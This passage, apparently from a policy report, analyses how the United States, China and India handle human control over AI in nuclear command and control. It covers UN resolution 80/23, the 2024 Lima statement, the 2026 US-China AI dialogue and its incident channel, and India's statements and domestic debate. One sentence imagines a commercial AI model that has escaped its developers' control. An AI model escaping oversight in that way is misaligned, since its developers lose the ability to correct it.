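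China's wording avoids this division but leaves unclear which weapons it covers. China's DF-26 missile has nuclear and conventional versions, and Beijing has not said whether both are "relevant". The 2024 statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so China could give AI a large role in launching the conventional version without breaking the statement. American officers might mistake that missile for a nuclear one.

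The exclusion of weapons already in use matters most for India. A framework on India's terms would not cover a dual-capable missile that fires only after a person approves. It is unclear whether the framework would cover that missile if India later gave it software to choose its own target.

Strict human control of nuclear weapons in one country offers limited protection against looser supervision of conventional weapons in another. A conventional missile launched on poor machine advice can force the target country to decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and its leader may follow every rule about human control and still order a nuclear response to a conventional attack.

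### The American declaration and the military AI summits

Larger groups of governments have also tried to agree on common wording. In November 2023 the US State Department published the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a set of voluntary commitments. It calls for accountable use of military AI within "a responsible human chain of command and control". According to SIPRI, 60 countries have endorsed it, but China and India have not. The quoted phrase would not settle the warning example either, because the officer and the leader both belong to the chain of command.

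A separate series of summits deals with Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The first, in 2023, produced a Call to Action for safeguards and human oversight. The second, in 2024, produced a Blueprint for Action that emphasised human control over the use of nuclear weapons. According to SIPRI, 58 countries backed the first document and 63 backed the second. SIPRI lists the United States as backing both, and China and India as backing neither. However, Reuters reported in 2023 that China had joined the Call to Action, so accounts of China's position conflict for that document but not for the Blueprint.

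China declined to endorse the Blueprint in September 2024 but affirmed human control over nuclear use with the United States that November, so it probably did not object to the principle itself. It may have objected to other parts of the document, or to accepting rules at a summit it regarded as led by the West. Either explanation suggests that American diplomats may have more success asking Beijing for a bilateral or parallel statement than asking it to sign a text others have written.

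The United States then became less willing to endorse such documents. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final declaration, according to Reuters. The United States and China did not. The American refusal was a larger change than the Chinese one, because the United States had supported both earlier documents.

### The talks on autonomous weapons

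China, India and the United States have all been active in the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, so they do not cover nuclear warning software. They are still useful for comparing how each government divides work between people and machines.

China argued in 2024 that states should prohibit "unacceptable" autonomous weapons by law and reduce the risks of "acceptable" ones. The United States has tried to define particular functions more exactly, such as "fire and forget", in which a weapon needs no further guidance from its operator after launch. India's exclusions would narrow the range of equipment under discussion. The three states disagree about scope as well as vocabulary, so a shared definition of autonomy would resolve only some of their disagreements.

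Nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons in September 2026, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The text was meant as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. A further round of talks in November ended with a commitment to develop regulations by 2028, according to Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Opposition from the United States, Russia and other large arms producers weakened the agreement and left open whether the future rules would be legally binding, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

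### What resolution 80/23 asks for

The General Assembly dealt directly with AI in nuclear command for the first time in December 2025. Mexico had led the negotiations on the text, which became resolution 80/23. It is not legally binding. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) has four operative paragraphs, the part of a resolution that sets out what the Assembly wants done:

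1. The Assembly demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI, until states eliminate nuclear weapons.
2. It urges nuclear-weapon states that have not already done so to publish policies affirming such control and explaining how it will work. Those policies should also state that the systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". States should voluntarily inform relevant forums about these measures, without prejudice to national security.
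3. It stresses the urgent need for common understandings, confidence-building measures and other steps to maintain human control and oversight.
4. It puts the subject on the provisional agenda of the Assembly's next session, which began in autumn 2026.

The resolution's opening demand is broader than any of the three states' own promises. American policy covers "critical" actions, and the US-China statement covers the decision to use nuclear weapons. The resolution covers the systems as a whole, including the warning software in the earlier example. But it does not define control or oversight, so a government could argue that the officer who passed on the alert provided both.

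The meaning of "initiate" is also uncertain. An alert from software starts the process that ends with the leader's order, so on a literal reading the software has initiated a decision. That reading would also rule out older automatic alarms that use no AI, which the drafters probably did not intend. If the word means only that software must not order a launch, the example complies.

The resolution's request for published policies may not apply to India, because India is not one of the "nuclear-weapon States" under the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the resolution does not specify whether it uses the term in the treaty's sense. The United States could reply that its 2022 review already meets much of the request, and China could point to the 2024 statement. Neither text explains in any detail how human control would work in practice.

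### How the three states voted, and why

The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The opponents were Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. China, India and Pakistan abstained, so no state with nuclear weapons voted in favour. The Assembly also voted that day on two wider resolutions about military AI and autonomous weapons.

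| Resolution | For, against, abstaining | United States | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI in nuclear command (80/23) | 118, 9, 44 | Against | Abstained | Abstained |
| AI in the military domain | 167, 5, 5 | Against | In favour or absent | In favour or absent |
| Lethal autonomous weapons | 164, 6, 7 | Against | Abstained | In favour or absent |

The United States, France and the United Kingdom objected that resolution 80/23 did not reflect the potential benefits of AI for NC3, according to a January 2026 commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. The complaint is accurate in that the preamble does not mention that AI might make a warning system more reliable, though it does welcome AI that could help verify disarmament.

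Other governments had similar reservations but voted differently. In the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, Switzerland said that the text could have done more to highlight how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war. It also thought the text neglected the particular difficulties of keeping nuclear weapons under human control, but it voted in favour. Japan wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities and abstained. Both explanations appear in the transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). The resolution's limited attention to AI's benefits therefore does not fully explain why the United States voted against it instead of abstaining.

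The US vote on the wider military AI resolution suggests a further reason for its opposition to the nuclear one. Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that the United States had supported a similar text in 2024, but in 2025 said that the new one risked leading to "a global governance regime" with centralised control over a critical technology. American diplomats made that objection to the wider resolution, so it does not establish what reason they gave for opposing the nuclear one. It does show that by late 2025 the administration was suspicious of United Nations rules on military AI in general.

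China's reason is less clear. RSIS describes it as similar to those of the other recognised nuclear powers, but their reasons differed. Russia argued that the nuclear-weapon states should discuss the subject among themselves before the General Assembly did, while the Western objection was about benefits. China might accept talks in a smaller group if it shares Russia's view, or support a more balanced text if it shares the Western one.

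None of these votes amounts to a rejection of human control. The preamble of resolution 80/23 cites the 2024 US-China statement and urges other states to make similar ones, yet one of the two countries behind that statement opposed the resolution and the other abstained. Egypt complained in the First Committee that the text had lost much of its ambition during negotiations and that the nuclear-weapon states still did not support it. Softening the language further may not be enough to win their support.

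### The 2026 session

The subject returned to the First Committee's provisional agenda in autumn 2026. On 3 November Mexico's foreign minister, Roberto Velasco, said that his country was promoting an international initiative to stop AI from deciding on the use of weapons of mass destruction (Luna, 2026, *México busca impedir que IA decida uso de armas de destrucción masiva*). Unlike resolution 80/23, that aim also covers chemical and biological weapons. No result is known for a successor resolution, so the votes of December 2025 remain the latest known positions of China, India and the United States on a United Nations text about AI in nuclear command.

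States without nuclear weapons have continued to support human control over them. Zócalo's *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares* (2026) reports that the 75 members of the treaty banning nuclear weapons called for such control at a conference in early December 2026. The nuclear powers did not attend.

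## What have the United States and China agreed so far?

The United States and China have made one joint statement about AI and nuclear weapons. In November 2024 their presidents affirmed that people must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026 the two governments created a general dialogue on AI and agreed to set up a channel for warning each other of AI incidents, but they did not say that either would cover nuclear weapons. Two months later an American official described a broader understanding about military AI, which neither government included in its written statements.

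### Geneva, May 2024

The American and Chinese governments held their first talks devoted to AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed to the talks when they met in California six months earlier. Officials from the White House's National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation, and the head of the Chinese foreign ministry's North American department led the Chinese one.

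The Americans wanted to discuss the risks of advanced AI and had said beforehand that their technology restrictions were not negotiable. China wanted to discuss those restrictions, which included limits on the chips it could buy. Afterwards the White House said its delegation had raised the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC". The Chinese foreign ministry said its delegation had taken a "stern position" on American pressure and favoured the United Nations as the main forum for governing AI.

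The two governments issued separate accounts of the Geneva meeting and no joint statement. Earlier that month, a State Department official had publicly invited China and Russia to match American, British and French assurances that only people would decide whether to use nuclear weapons, but China gave no such assurance in Geneva. Neither government committed to anything at the meeting, and no second round took place before Biden left office.

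### Lima, November 2024

Biden and Xi met again in Lima on 16 November 2024. The American readout (a government's own summary of a meeting), which Lonergan quotes, says they agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". It also says both countries should develop military AI in a "prudent and responsible manner".

The commitment is narrow. The presidents affirmed a need but did not set out a procedure for meeting it or arrange for officials to work one out. An October 2025 RSIS commentary describes the statement as a political declaration, not a binding treaty. It also notes that the statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons and not the use of AI elsewhere in NC3, which both countries have been exploring.

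The statement's narrow scope probably helps explain why China agreed to it in Lima after offering no such commitment in Geneva. The statement did not require China to disclose anything about its forces or give up any technology it was likely to want.

Little followed for more than a year. RSIS noted that neither the Trump administration's AI Action Plan nor China's Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 dealt with AI in nuclear command. Given the state of relations, RSIS thought the two countries were unlikely to build on the Lima statement in the short term. That forecast has held for nuclear weapons, but in 2026 the two governments returned to the subject of AI in general.

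### Washington, September 2026

President Donald Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026 and in Washington in September. The weekend before the Washington summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. Lonergan reports that the Americans proposed a dialogue through which each country could notify the other of AI-related national security incidents. Bessent said the aim was "moving from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers.

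The leaders adopted most of this proposal. Each government then published its own version, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The last two entries in the table's right-hand column come from China's separate readout of the leaders' conversation, which Lonergan quotes.

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "AI Dialogue" |
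| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Misuse of AI | Not in the passage on the dialogue | The countries can "jointly prevent" it |
| Human control | Not in the passage on the dialogue | AI "must be kept under human control" |

The Trump administration prefers to call all AI "super intelligence" (SI), although researchers usually reserve the word for a machine far more capable than people. The White House said both countries had agreed to use the term, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Chinese officials still wrote "AI" in their own version, published the next day. The difference is harmless as long as both governments mean all AI, but it would matter in an emergency if an official in one capital took an "SI incident" to mean only a failure of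 the most advanced models.

The sentence on human control is a larger difference. Lonergan thinks it echoes the 2024 statement, and the wording is similar. But it applies to AI in general and does not mention nuclear weapons. It also appears only in the Chinese account, so it is weak evidence of what Trump accepted.

The two governments committed to exchanging views and setting up a channel. Lonergan observes that neither step would limit AI development or change the balance of AI power, and neither includes enforcement or verification. She therefore judges them as confidence-building measures, not arms control.

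### Has the dialogue met?

On 24 September, a Chinese Commerce Ministry spokesman said China and the United States had just held their "first dialogue" on AI, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The meeting was part of the eighth round of their economic and trade talks and took place before the leaders announced the dialogue's creation, which is why both governments wrote of the "next" exchange.

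It is unclear whether that next exchange took place. On 10 November Bessent said the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement "firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). No known report describes a separate working session in November. The governments might count the leaders' own conversation as the promised exchange, or they might have missed their deadline.

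The announcement of the dialogue did not name anyone to lead it. Bessent has spoken for the American side, and his counterpart in the trade talks is He. In Geneva, diplomats and security officials had led both delegations. One advantage of the change is that Bessent and He meet often and report to their presidents. But neither man runs missile warning centres, and neither government has announced that military officers will take part.

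At the same summit, the two governments agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Military officers may therefore have a forum separate from the AI safety channel. A fault in early-warning software would concern both forums, since it would be an AI incident and a military crisis, but the published wording does not assign it to either.

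### Does the incident channel exist?

The two governments have agreed to create an incident channel, but there is no public evidence that it works yet. On 10 November, Bessent still described it as something they had "agreed to establish". A week later, public statements had not explained who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

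Officials have also not said what counts as an incident. Berkowitz writes that it is unclear which events would be serious enough for the channel, or what notice each side would give. The American proposal before the summit concerned national security incidents, which could include military accidents. Bessent later spoke of serious incidents involving a country's models, which suggests he meant commercial systems such as those behind chatbots. If so, China would use the channel to report that a Chinese company's model had escaped its developers' control, but perhaps not that a radar program had mistaken a satellite launch for a missile.

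Some commentators' comparison of the channel to the Cold War hotline is too generous for now, because the hotline agreement settled practical details that the United States and China have yet to announce for this channel.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met on 19 November at a summit of Pacific Rim economies in Shenzhen, their third meeting that year. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports that they met for an hour and showed unusual personal warmth.

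Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" on AI, but gave no details. China's account called for keeping AI "always under human control". Thorbecke (2026) reports both statements in *The AI arms race has a new front*. In September, Trump had said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. He also told the other leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). These positions are compatible if he accepts limits he negotiates with Xi but rejects any that other countries help to write.

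Bessent made the most specific claim. In a television interview on 20 November, he called an understanding on military AI one of the main achievements of the trip. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing it in several ways. He first said that people should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that no "major military operation" should start "without a human being involved".

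These descriptions set different limits. "Any military decisions" would cover a drone selecting its route or a program selecting which radar signal to display, while "major" operations would exclude both. The word "major" would also let each government decide what counts. A blockade of Taiwan surely would count, but one patrol drone firing on another might not, even though that could start a war.

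Voice of America (2026) reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that the understanding did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. Chinese officials may have accepted the idea in conversation but preferred not to publish it, or Bessent may have described a general remark by Xi about human control as a military agreement. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the understanding would work more than a week after the summit.

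Trump and Xi did sign a joint declaration about nuclear weapons that day, with Russia's president, Vladimir Putin. It repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but set no date. Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026), in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, call the declaration symbolic. They add that China has long resisted formal nuclear talks, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, lists reform of the United Nations, fuel supplies, limits on international courts and the danger of nuclear war among the three leaders' points of agreement, but not AI.

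In Shenzhen, the leaders discussed both human control of AI and nuclear risk, but nothing published from the meeting links the two. The declaration would have been a natural place to repeat the sentence from Lima. The dialogue it promises could still take up the subject, and China's willingness to endorse any dialogue on nuclear risk is notable given its earlier resistance.

### Wider words, weaker words

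The statements made since 2024 cover more kinds of AI than the Lima statement, but they are less exact.

| Date | Where the wording comes from | What it covers | Role for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Statement by both presidents | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Control |
| September 2026 | Chinese readout | All AI | Control |
| November 2026 | Chinese account | All AI | Control, "always" |
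| November 2026 | Bessent's interview | "Any" military decisions, or "major" ones | Involvement |

A good argument for the wider wording is that a war between the United States and China would probably begin with conventional weapons, which the 2024 statement does not cover. AI could cause the first shots or make the fighting spread. Bessent's version would require a person to take part in launching any major conventional attack, including one with a dual-capable missile.

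For nuclear weapons themselves, however, "involved" is weaker than "control". If a leader switched on a system that launches missiles by itself when its sensors detect an attack, a person would have been involved, but most people would not say that a person controlled the later decision to fire. The 2024 wording therefore gives China a reason to object to such a system, while Bessent's wording might permit it.

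The Chinese formula has the opposite weakness, because "control" is a strong word but hard to apply to all AI at once. A government can say that a chatbot, a targeting program and a missile warning system are all under human control while supervising each very differently.

On balance, the 2026 wording adds little to the nuclear pledge and could blur it. Diplomats could easily treat the general phrase as a replacement, since it is newer and both current leaders seem comfortable with it, though this has not happened so far. Neither government has withdrawn the 2024 statement, and Bessent's account does not contradict it, because a nuclear strike is plainly a major military operation. The 2024 sentence is the only one of the four that mentions nuclear weapons and was issued by both countries together. A new joint text would be stronger if it repeated that sentence and added a separate one about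 conventional forces.

### Supporters and critics

Supporters can point out that the process has grown under two very different American presidents. Biden and Xi produced the nuclear statement, and Trump, who has discarded much of Biden's AI policy, agreed to a dialogue and spoke of guardrails. Analysts quoted by CBS News saw no breakthrough in September but thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating. Lonergan sees a common interest, since both governments worry about AI in decisions on nuclear use. She adds that China's leaders fear AI partly as a threat to the Communist Party's rule.

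But the repeated statements are not fully consistent. The words "human control" came from Xi in both September and November, and what the United States published about the dialogue does not include them. Support from the Trump administration consists mainly of Bessent's remarks. Those remarks are still evidence of American policy, because a Treasury secretary who had just returned from the summit is unlikely to have invented a commitment that would bind his own country's armed forces, but they are weaker evidence of Chinese policy.

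Critics object that the two countries have defined none of the important terms, cannot verify each other's compliance and have left soldiers out of the AI talks. The lack of verification is the least serious of these objections to the Lima statement, because neither leader has much reason to let a machine decide on nuclear war. It matters more for a promise about all military decisions, because armed forces would be tempted to break that promise whenever speed gave them an advantage.

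The lack of definitions is more damaging. Measures that have lasted, such as the 1988 agreement on missile launches, specify exactly what officers must do. An American or Chinese officer trying to comply with the 2026 understandings would not know whom to call, about what, or how soon.

Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association welcomed the Shenzhen declaration's sentence on nuclear war but told Renshaw and Hunnicutt that "we need much more than rhetoric." His complaint applies at least as well to the AI talks.

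### Chips and the AI race

The technology dispute that divided the delegations in Geneva has continued alongside the summits. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Bessent said afterwards that the most advanced Nvidia chip China could buy under licence was still the H200, which he called second-tier. He also said Chinese companies were ordering few H200s because they wanted to develop their own chips.

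Bessent argued that this competition would not affect the understanding on military AI. He is probably right about decisions to launch nuclear weapons. Neither country would fall behind in AI by keeping those decisions with its leader, so a government can believe, as Trump said in September, that "whoever wins AI wins" and still keep the 2024 pledge.

Competition is more of a problem for the incident channel, because a government that reports a failure gives its rival useful information. Bessent said in the same interview that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks is for American companies to keep their lead. A Chinese official who reported a serious fault in a Chinese model would have to expect Washington to cite the report as a reason for more controls. An American official might fear that China would learn which weaknesses to exploit. Both governments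 could therefore support the channel in principle but seldom use it.

The venue may add to this difficulty. China's Commerce Ministry places the AI dialogue within the trade talks, and the current trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, according to Ng. If the truce collapsed, the AI talks could stop for reasons unrelated to AI, much as China suspended the maritime talks in 2022 over a visit to Taiwan. The trade setting might also help, since both sides want the trade talks to continue and could use them to keep the AI dialogue going.

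So far the chip controls have not stopped the leaders from meeting. Xi welcomed Trump at the airport two days after the November restrictions. On 28 September, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman had said that China was willing to continue the AI exchanges and repeated that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Washington rejects global rules, so the bilateral dialogue is one of the few places where both governments will discuss AI. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could name the officials responsible for the bilateral channel.

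## Why has India stayed outside, and what could bring it in?

India has told disarmament meetings several times since October 2025 that people would make any decision to use nuclear weapons. Accounts in which India has made no commitment on AI in its nuclear forces are therefore out of date, and the 2003 press release on nuclear command is no longer its most recent statement on who decides. But India abstained on resolution 80/23, has not joined any other state in a declaration on the subject, and has not explained how its leaders would stay in charge of a decision that software had helped to prepare.

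### What India has told the United Nations

*Statement by Ambassador Anupam Ray in the Thematic Debate on Nuclear Weapons* (Ray, 2025) contains India's earliest known statement that the decision to use nuclear weapons "would be taken by humans". Speaking in the First Committee on 21 October 2025, Ray also acknowledged that AI in nuclear command "raises questions". India (2025) repeated the sentence about human decisions in November, when it explained its abstention. In February 2026, Foreign Secretary Vikram Misri raised the point at the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating forum in Geneva, where India (2026) described it as already "clarified". The latest version, from 19 October 2026, appears in IANS's *India offers to put no-first-use of nuclear weapons commitment into multilateral legal* (2026).

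| Date | Occasion | Who decides on nuclear use | What else India said about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 October 2025 | First Committee debate | Humans "would" | It "raises questions" in nuclear command |
| November 2025 | Explanation of its abstention | Humans "would" | It could improve nuclear command |
| 24 February 2026 | Conference on Disarmament | Humans "would" | India has a framework for evaluating military AI |
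| 19 October 2026 | First Committee debate | Humans "should" | India espouses human decision as a "principle" |

"Would" describes what India would do, while "should" sets a standard for every nuclear-armed state. The change may be an accident of drafting. Manish Tewari, who delivered the October 2026 statement, is a member of parliament from the opposition Congress party, which suggests the position has support beyond the government.

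India's sentence is about as broad as the one the American and Chinese presidents agreed on in Lima. Both concern the decision to use nuclear weapons, and neither mentions the warnings and advice that lead up to it.

India has said more about AI in war generally than about AI and nuclear weapons. In late November 2026 its ambassador to the United Nations called for human oversight of AI in armed conflict, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India Calls for Human Oversight in AI Use During Armed Conflicts* (2026). India's Strategic Forces Command has made no known public statement on AI.

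These statements make SIPRI's survey partly out of date. Its finding that Indian envoys refuse to discuss AI and nuclear weapons rests partly on the 2018 interviews, and its account of India does not mention the statements of autumn 2025. The survey is still right about the lack of detail.

### The reasons India gives

Explaining its abstention, India called AI in nuclear command "a very complex subject" that needed further discussion, partly because states understand the main concepts differently. It added that AI could benefit nuclear command, and that nobody should stigmatise a whole technology.

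The complaint about concepts is well founded. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI–nuclear nexus* (2025) found it largely unclear what governments mean by "human-in-the-loop" or "meaningful human control", and concluded that this confusion was holding back common standards. But resolution 80/23 called for common understandings, so a government that wanted to discuss the terms further could just as well have voted for it.

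India's second reason, that AI may have benefits, is similar to the Western nuclear powers' objection, but India did not think it serious enough to vote against the text.

The worry about stigma is harder to connect with a resolution on nuclear command. In February India explained the worry in terms of development, saying that new technologies can reduce poverty and matter particularly to a country like India. Officials may also fear that rules about one dangerous use of AI would become a reason to restrict sales of the technology. India faced similar restrictions on advanced equipment after its nuclear tests. This connection is an inference, and India did not make it.

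India has supported at least one United Nations text on military AI despite disliking part of its wording. It voted for the wider resolution that year but abstained on two of its paragraphs. In a separate explanation, India (2025) said that it does not accept obligations under human rights law in armed conflict, which it considers a matter for the laws of war.

### The reasons others infer

India has not cited the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a reason for its abstention, but its dislike of obligations that come from the treaty is well documented. Before a vote on a Middle East resolution in October 2025, India (2025) argued that calling on countries outside the treaty to join it conflicts with the principle that states consent freely to treaties.

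The treaty also determines who attends many of the relevant meetings. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) noted both interest in AI at a preparatory meeting for the treaty's review conference and calls for the five recognised nuclear powers to discuss AI in nuclear command among themselves. India is neither a party to the treaty nor one of the five, so it would not help shape any understanding reached there.

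In *Human Control and India's Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI*, Ballawar (2026), who used to work with India's foreign ministry, argues that India abstained mainly because the resolution did not fully reflect the concerns of nuclear-armed states outside the treaty. On this reading, India wanted a more inclusive way of making rules. The argument fits India's general diplomacy, but it is Ballawar's interpretation and goes beyond what India told the committee.

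India's broader distrust of rules written by others is documented for disarmament but only inferred for AI. In the same explanation of vote, India supported a resolution on a group of experts to study how to verify disarmament, but demanded separate votes on four paragraphs. It wanted the group to consist of government experts, decide by consensus and be supervised by the Conference on Disarmament. Consensus would let India block any conclusion it disliked.

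India's two nuclear-armed neighbours give it another reason to avoid binding itself. Sameer Patil and Rahul Rawat of ORF, a New Delhi research institute, argue in *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) that India has to keep pace with China and Pakistan, and that the rapid spread of AI on the battlefield means it "cannot afford doctrinal rigidity". They want India to modernise its nuclear command so that it could still retaliate after an attack. A government that agreed with them might promise to leave the final decision to use nuclear weapons to people but refuse to limit the software that supports that decision. Officially, India says its capabilities are "not directed against any specific actor".

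The need to protect a small arsenal is the least documented of these reasons. India's land-based missiles depend on staying hidden, so its officials would have good grounds for refusing to discuss software used to move, hide or communicate with them. India is not known to have given this as the reason for its position on AI.

### China and the question of equality

The evidence that China is reluctant to treat India as a nuclear equal comes mainly from outside experts. One reason for this reluctance is that India is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Another, according to Kulkarni's summary of the 2022 workshop, is that China sees itself as a regional and global leader and as the only Asian country with a permanent seat on the Security Council. China therefore has little wish to raise India's standing by holding talks as equals, and an Indian government would find talks on any other terms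 hard to defend at home.

China and India's nuclear policies would otherwise give them much to discuss. Both have pledged no first use, regard nuclear weapons mainly as protection against blackmail, and reject the treaty that bans them. Experts at the workshop did not consider their rivalry a likely cause of nuclear war, partly because nuclear weapons have played such a small part in it. For the same reason, Chinese and Indian officials have had little practice at reading each other's nuclear signals. Relations have improved somewhat since the workshop, but China has not publicly changed its view of India's nuclear status.

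Kulkarni points out that China, India and Pakistan already discuss terrorism and separatism in the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a regional security group. China is evidently willing to talk with the other two when the subject is not nuclear. Beijing might, for example, accept talks on how to test military software more readily than talks on nuclear command, even if engineers would use the same tests for both.

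### Why a pledge would cost India little

India's political leaders have always kept the armed forces at some distance from nuclear weapons. An ORF paper finds little sign that India will automate its nuclear command in the short to medium term, because of this political control and its still-young military AI industry. A system that launched by itself would also take away the Political Council's sole power to authorise nuclear use.

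India's no-first-use policy also gives it less reason to hurry, because it plans only to retaliate. Since 1998 India has sponsored a yearly resolution against keeping nuclear weapons on hair-trigger alert, because of the risk of accidental use. Ballawar observes that AI makes this argument more urgent by shortening the time for deliberation. A formal pledge on AI would fit India's campaign against hair-trigger alert.

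Two points weaken the argument somewhat. India and China are both deploying missiles at sea and storing others in sealed canisters, which makes them easier to move and quicker to launch. According to Kulkarni, this could make it harder for either country to keep its weapons off alert. The strategist Bharat Karnad also contends that India's doctrine is more flexible than the official version, citing a statement by Shivshankar Menon, a former national security adviser, that India might use nuclear weapons first in some situations. If Karnad is right, India may have more use for speed than its public policy implies, although it would still not need a machine to order a launch.

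### Menon's proposal and Karnad's reply

The best-known Indian proposal for a pledge dates from May 2023. In ThePrint's *India should declare that AI will not be used to autonomously launch*, Prakash Menon, a retired lieutenant general and former military adviser in India's national security establishment, called on India to rule out letting AI launch nuclear weapons on its own.

Karnad (2023) replied furiously three days later in *A lot of Twaddle about AI and nuclear weapons, tacnukes*, calling the proposal "at once foolish and dangerous". Karnad, who had helped to draft India's nuclear doctrine, argued that nobody yet knew what AI could do for armed forces and that India was still at "the starting block". Giving up the technology now, he argued, would deprive India of bargaining power it had yet to gain. He also doubted that other countries would follow India's example.

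Karnad argued from India's own history that moral gestures had twice left the country weaker. In the 1950s Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru campaigned against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, and India signed the resulting treaty in 1963. Any Indian test then had to take place underground, which was much more expensive. India also hesitated to test in the 1960s, when it could have qualified as one of the nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

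Karnad describes Menon's proposal more broadly than its title does, and attacks the idea of giving up AI throughout India's nuclear forces and the systems that support them. His comparison with the test ban is a good argument against that idea, because India might later want AI to interpret radar data or keep communications working, just as it later wanted to test. It is a poor argument against a promise to forgo autonomous launch, because India has no evident reason to want that capability.

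Karnad also warned foreigners not to assume that retired Indian officers know what their government thinks. This sensible advice applies to other commentators too. But within two and a half years, the government adopted a position close to Menon's on the narrow question, though there is no evidence that his article influenced it.

Other writers have since proposed wider limits. The Takshashila Institution's *A Proposed Stance for India on LAWS* (2025) recommends that no country include lethal autonomous weapons in its nuclear force. That would rule out an uncrewed nuclear bomber or submarine that chose its own targets, even if a person had sent it out. The Pacific Forum, a research institute in Hawaii, has urged Indian diplomats to insist that AI cannot be a nuclear commander and that every decision to use force must involve a human chain of command.

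Sethi (2026) stresses that AI depends on its training data and may be poor at seeing events in context, so its advice could be flawed even when a person gives the order. SIPRI reports that retired Indian officers have recommended human oversight, transparency and confidence-building measures. Indian experts broadly agree that people should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, but they disagree on how far the government should limit its other uses of AI.

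### Would a pledge expose anything?

A pledge about the final decision would not reveal where India keeps its missiles, what its radars can detect or which software it uses. India has already published the substance of such a pledge, so repeating it alongside other states would add political weight but disclose nothing new.

It would confirm that India has no machine that would retaliate if its leaders were killed. An enemy might then hope that a sudden strike on New Delhi would prevent any response. But the alternative chains of command that India announced in 2003 already address this danger, because they let people retaliate without a machine.

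A pledge to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons would risk exposing sensitive information only when other governments asked how that control works in practice, which resolution 80/23 invites states to explain. A full answer might reveal which warnings come from software and how long officers have to check them. India could reasonably make the pledge without explaining it, although that would do less to reassure its neighbours.

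Karnad's point about bargaining power is somewhat weaker now that India has given its assurance without getting anything in return. India could still bargain over promises about the software that informs a decision, which no Indian statement has covered.

### Does Pakistan have to take part?

The danger of a mistake is probably greater between India and Pakistan than between India and China. Khan (2026) writes that automated air defences and AI-assisted targeting could leave commanders only seconds to verify a threat, in a rivalry where conventional clashes quickly lead to nuclear signalling. Pakistan is developing its own AI and drones, mainly to offset India's technological lead. It reserves the right to use nuclear weapons first, and according to Kulkarni, its short-range weapons suggest that local commanders may receive advance authority to fire them.

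India resists diplomacy that pairs it with Pakistan. Kulkarni reports that India does not consider Pakistan its peer. In a debate about conventional weapons, India (2024) rejected the idea of preserving a regional balance as "unrealistic and unacceptable", because states' security concerns extend beyond their own region. India's main concern of this kind is China.

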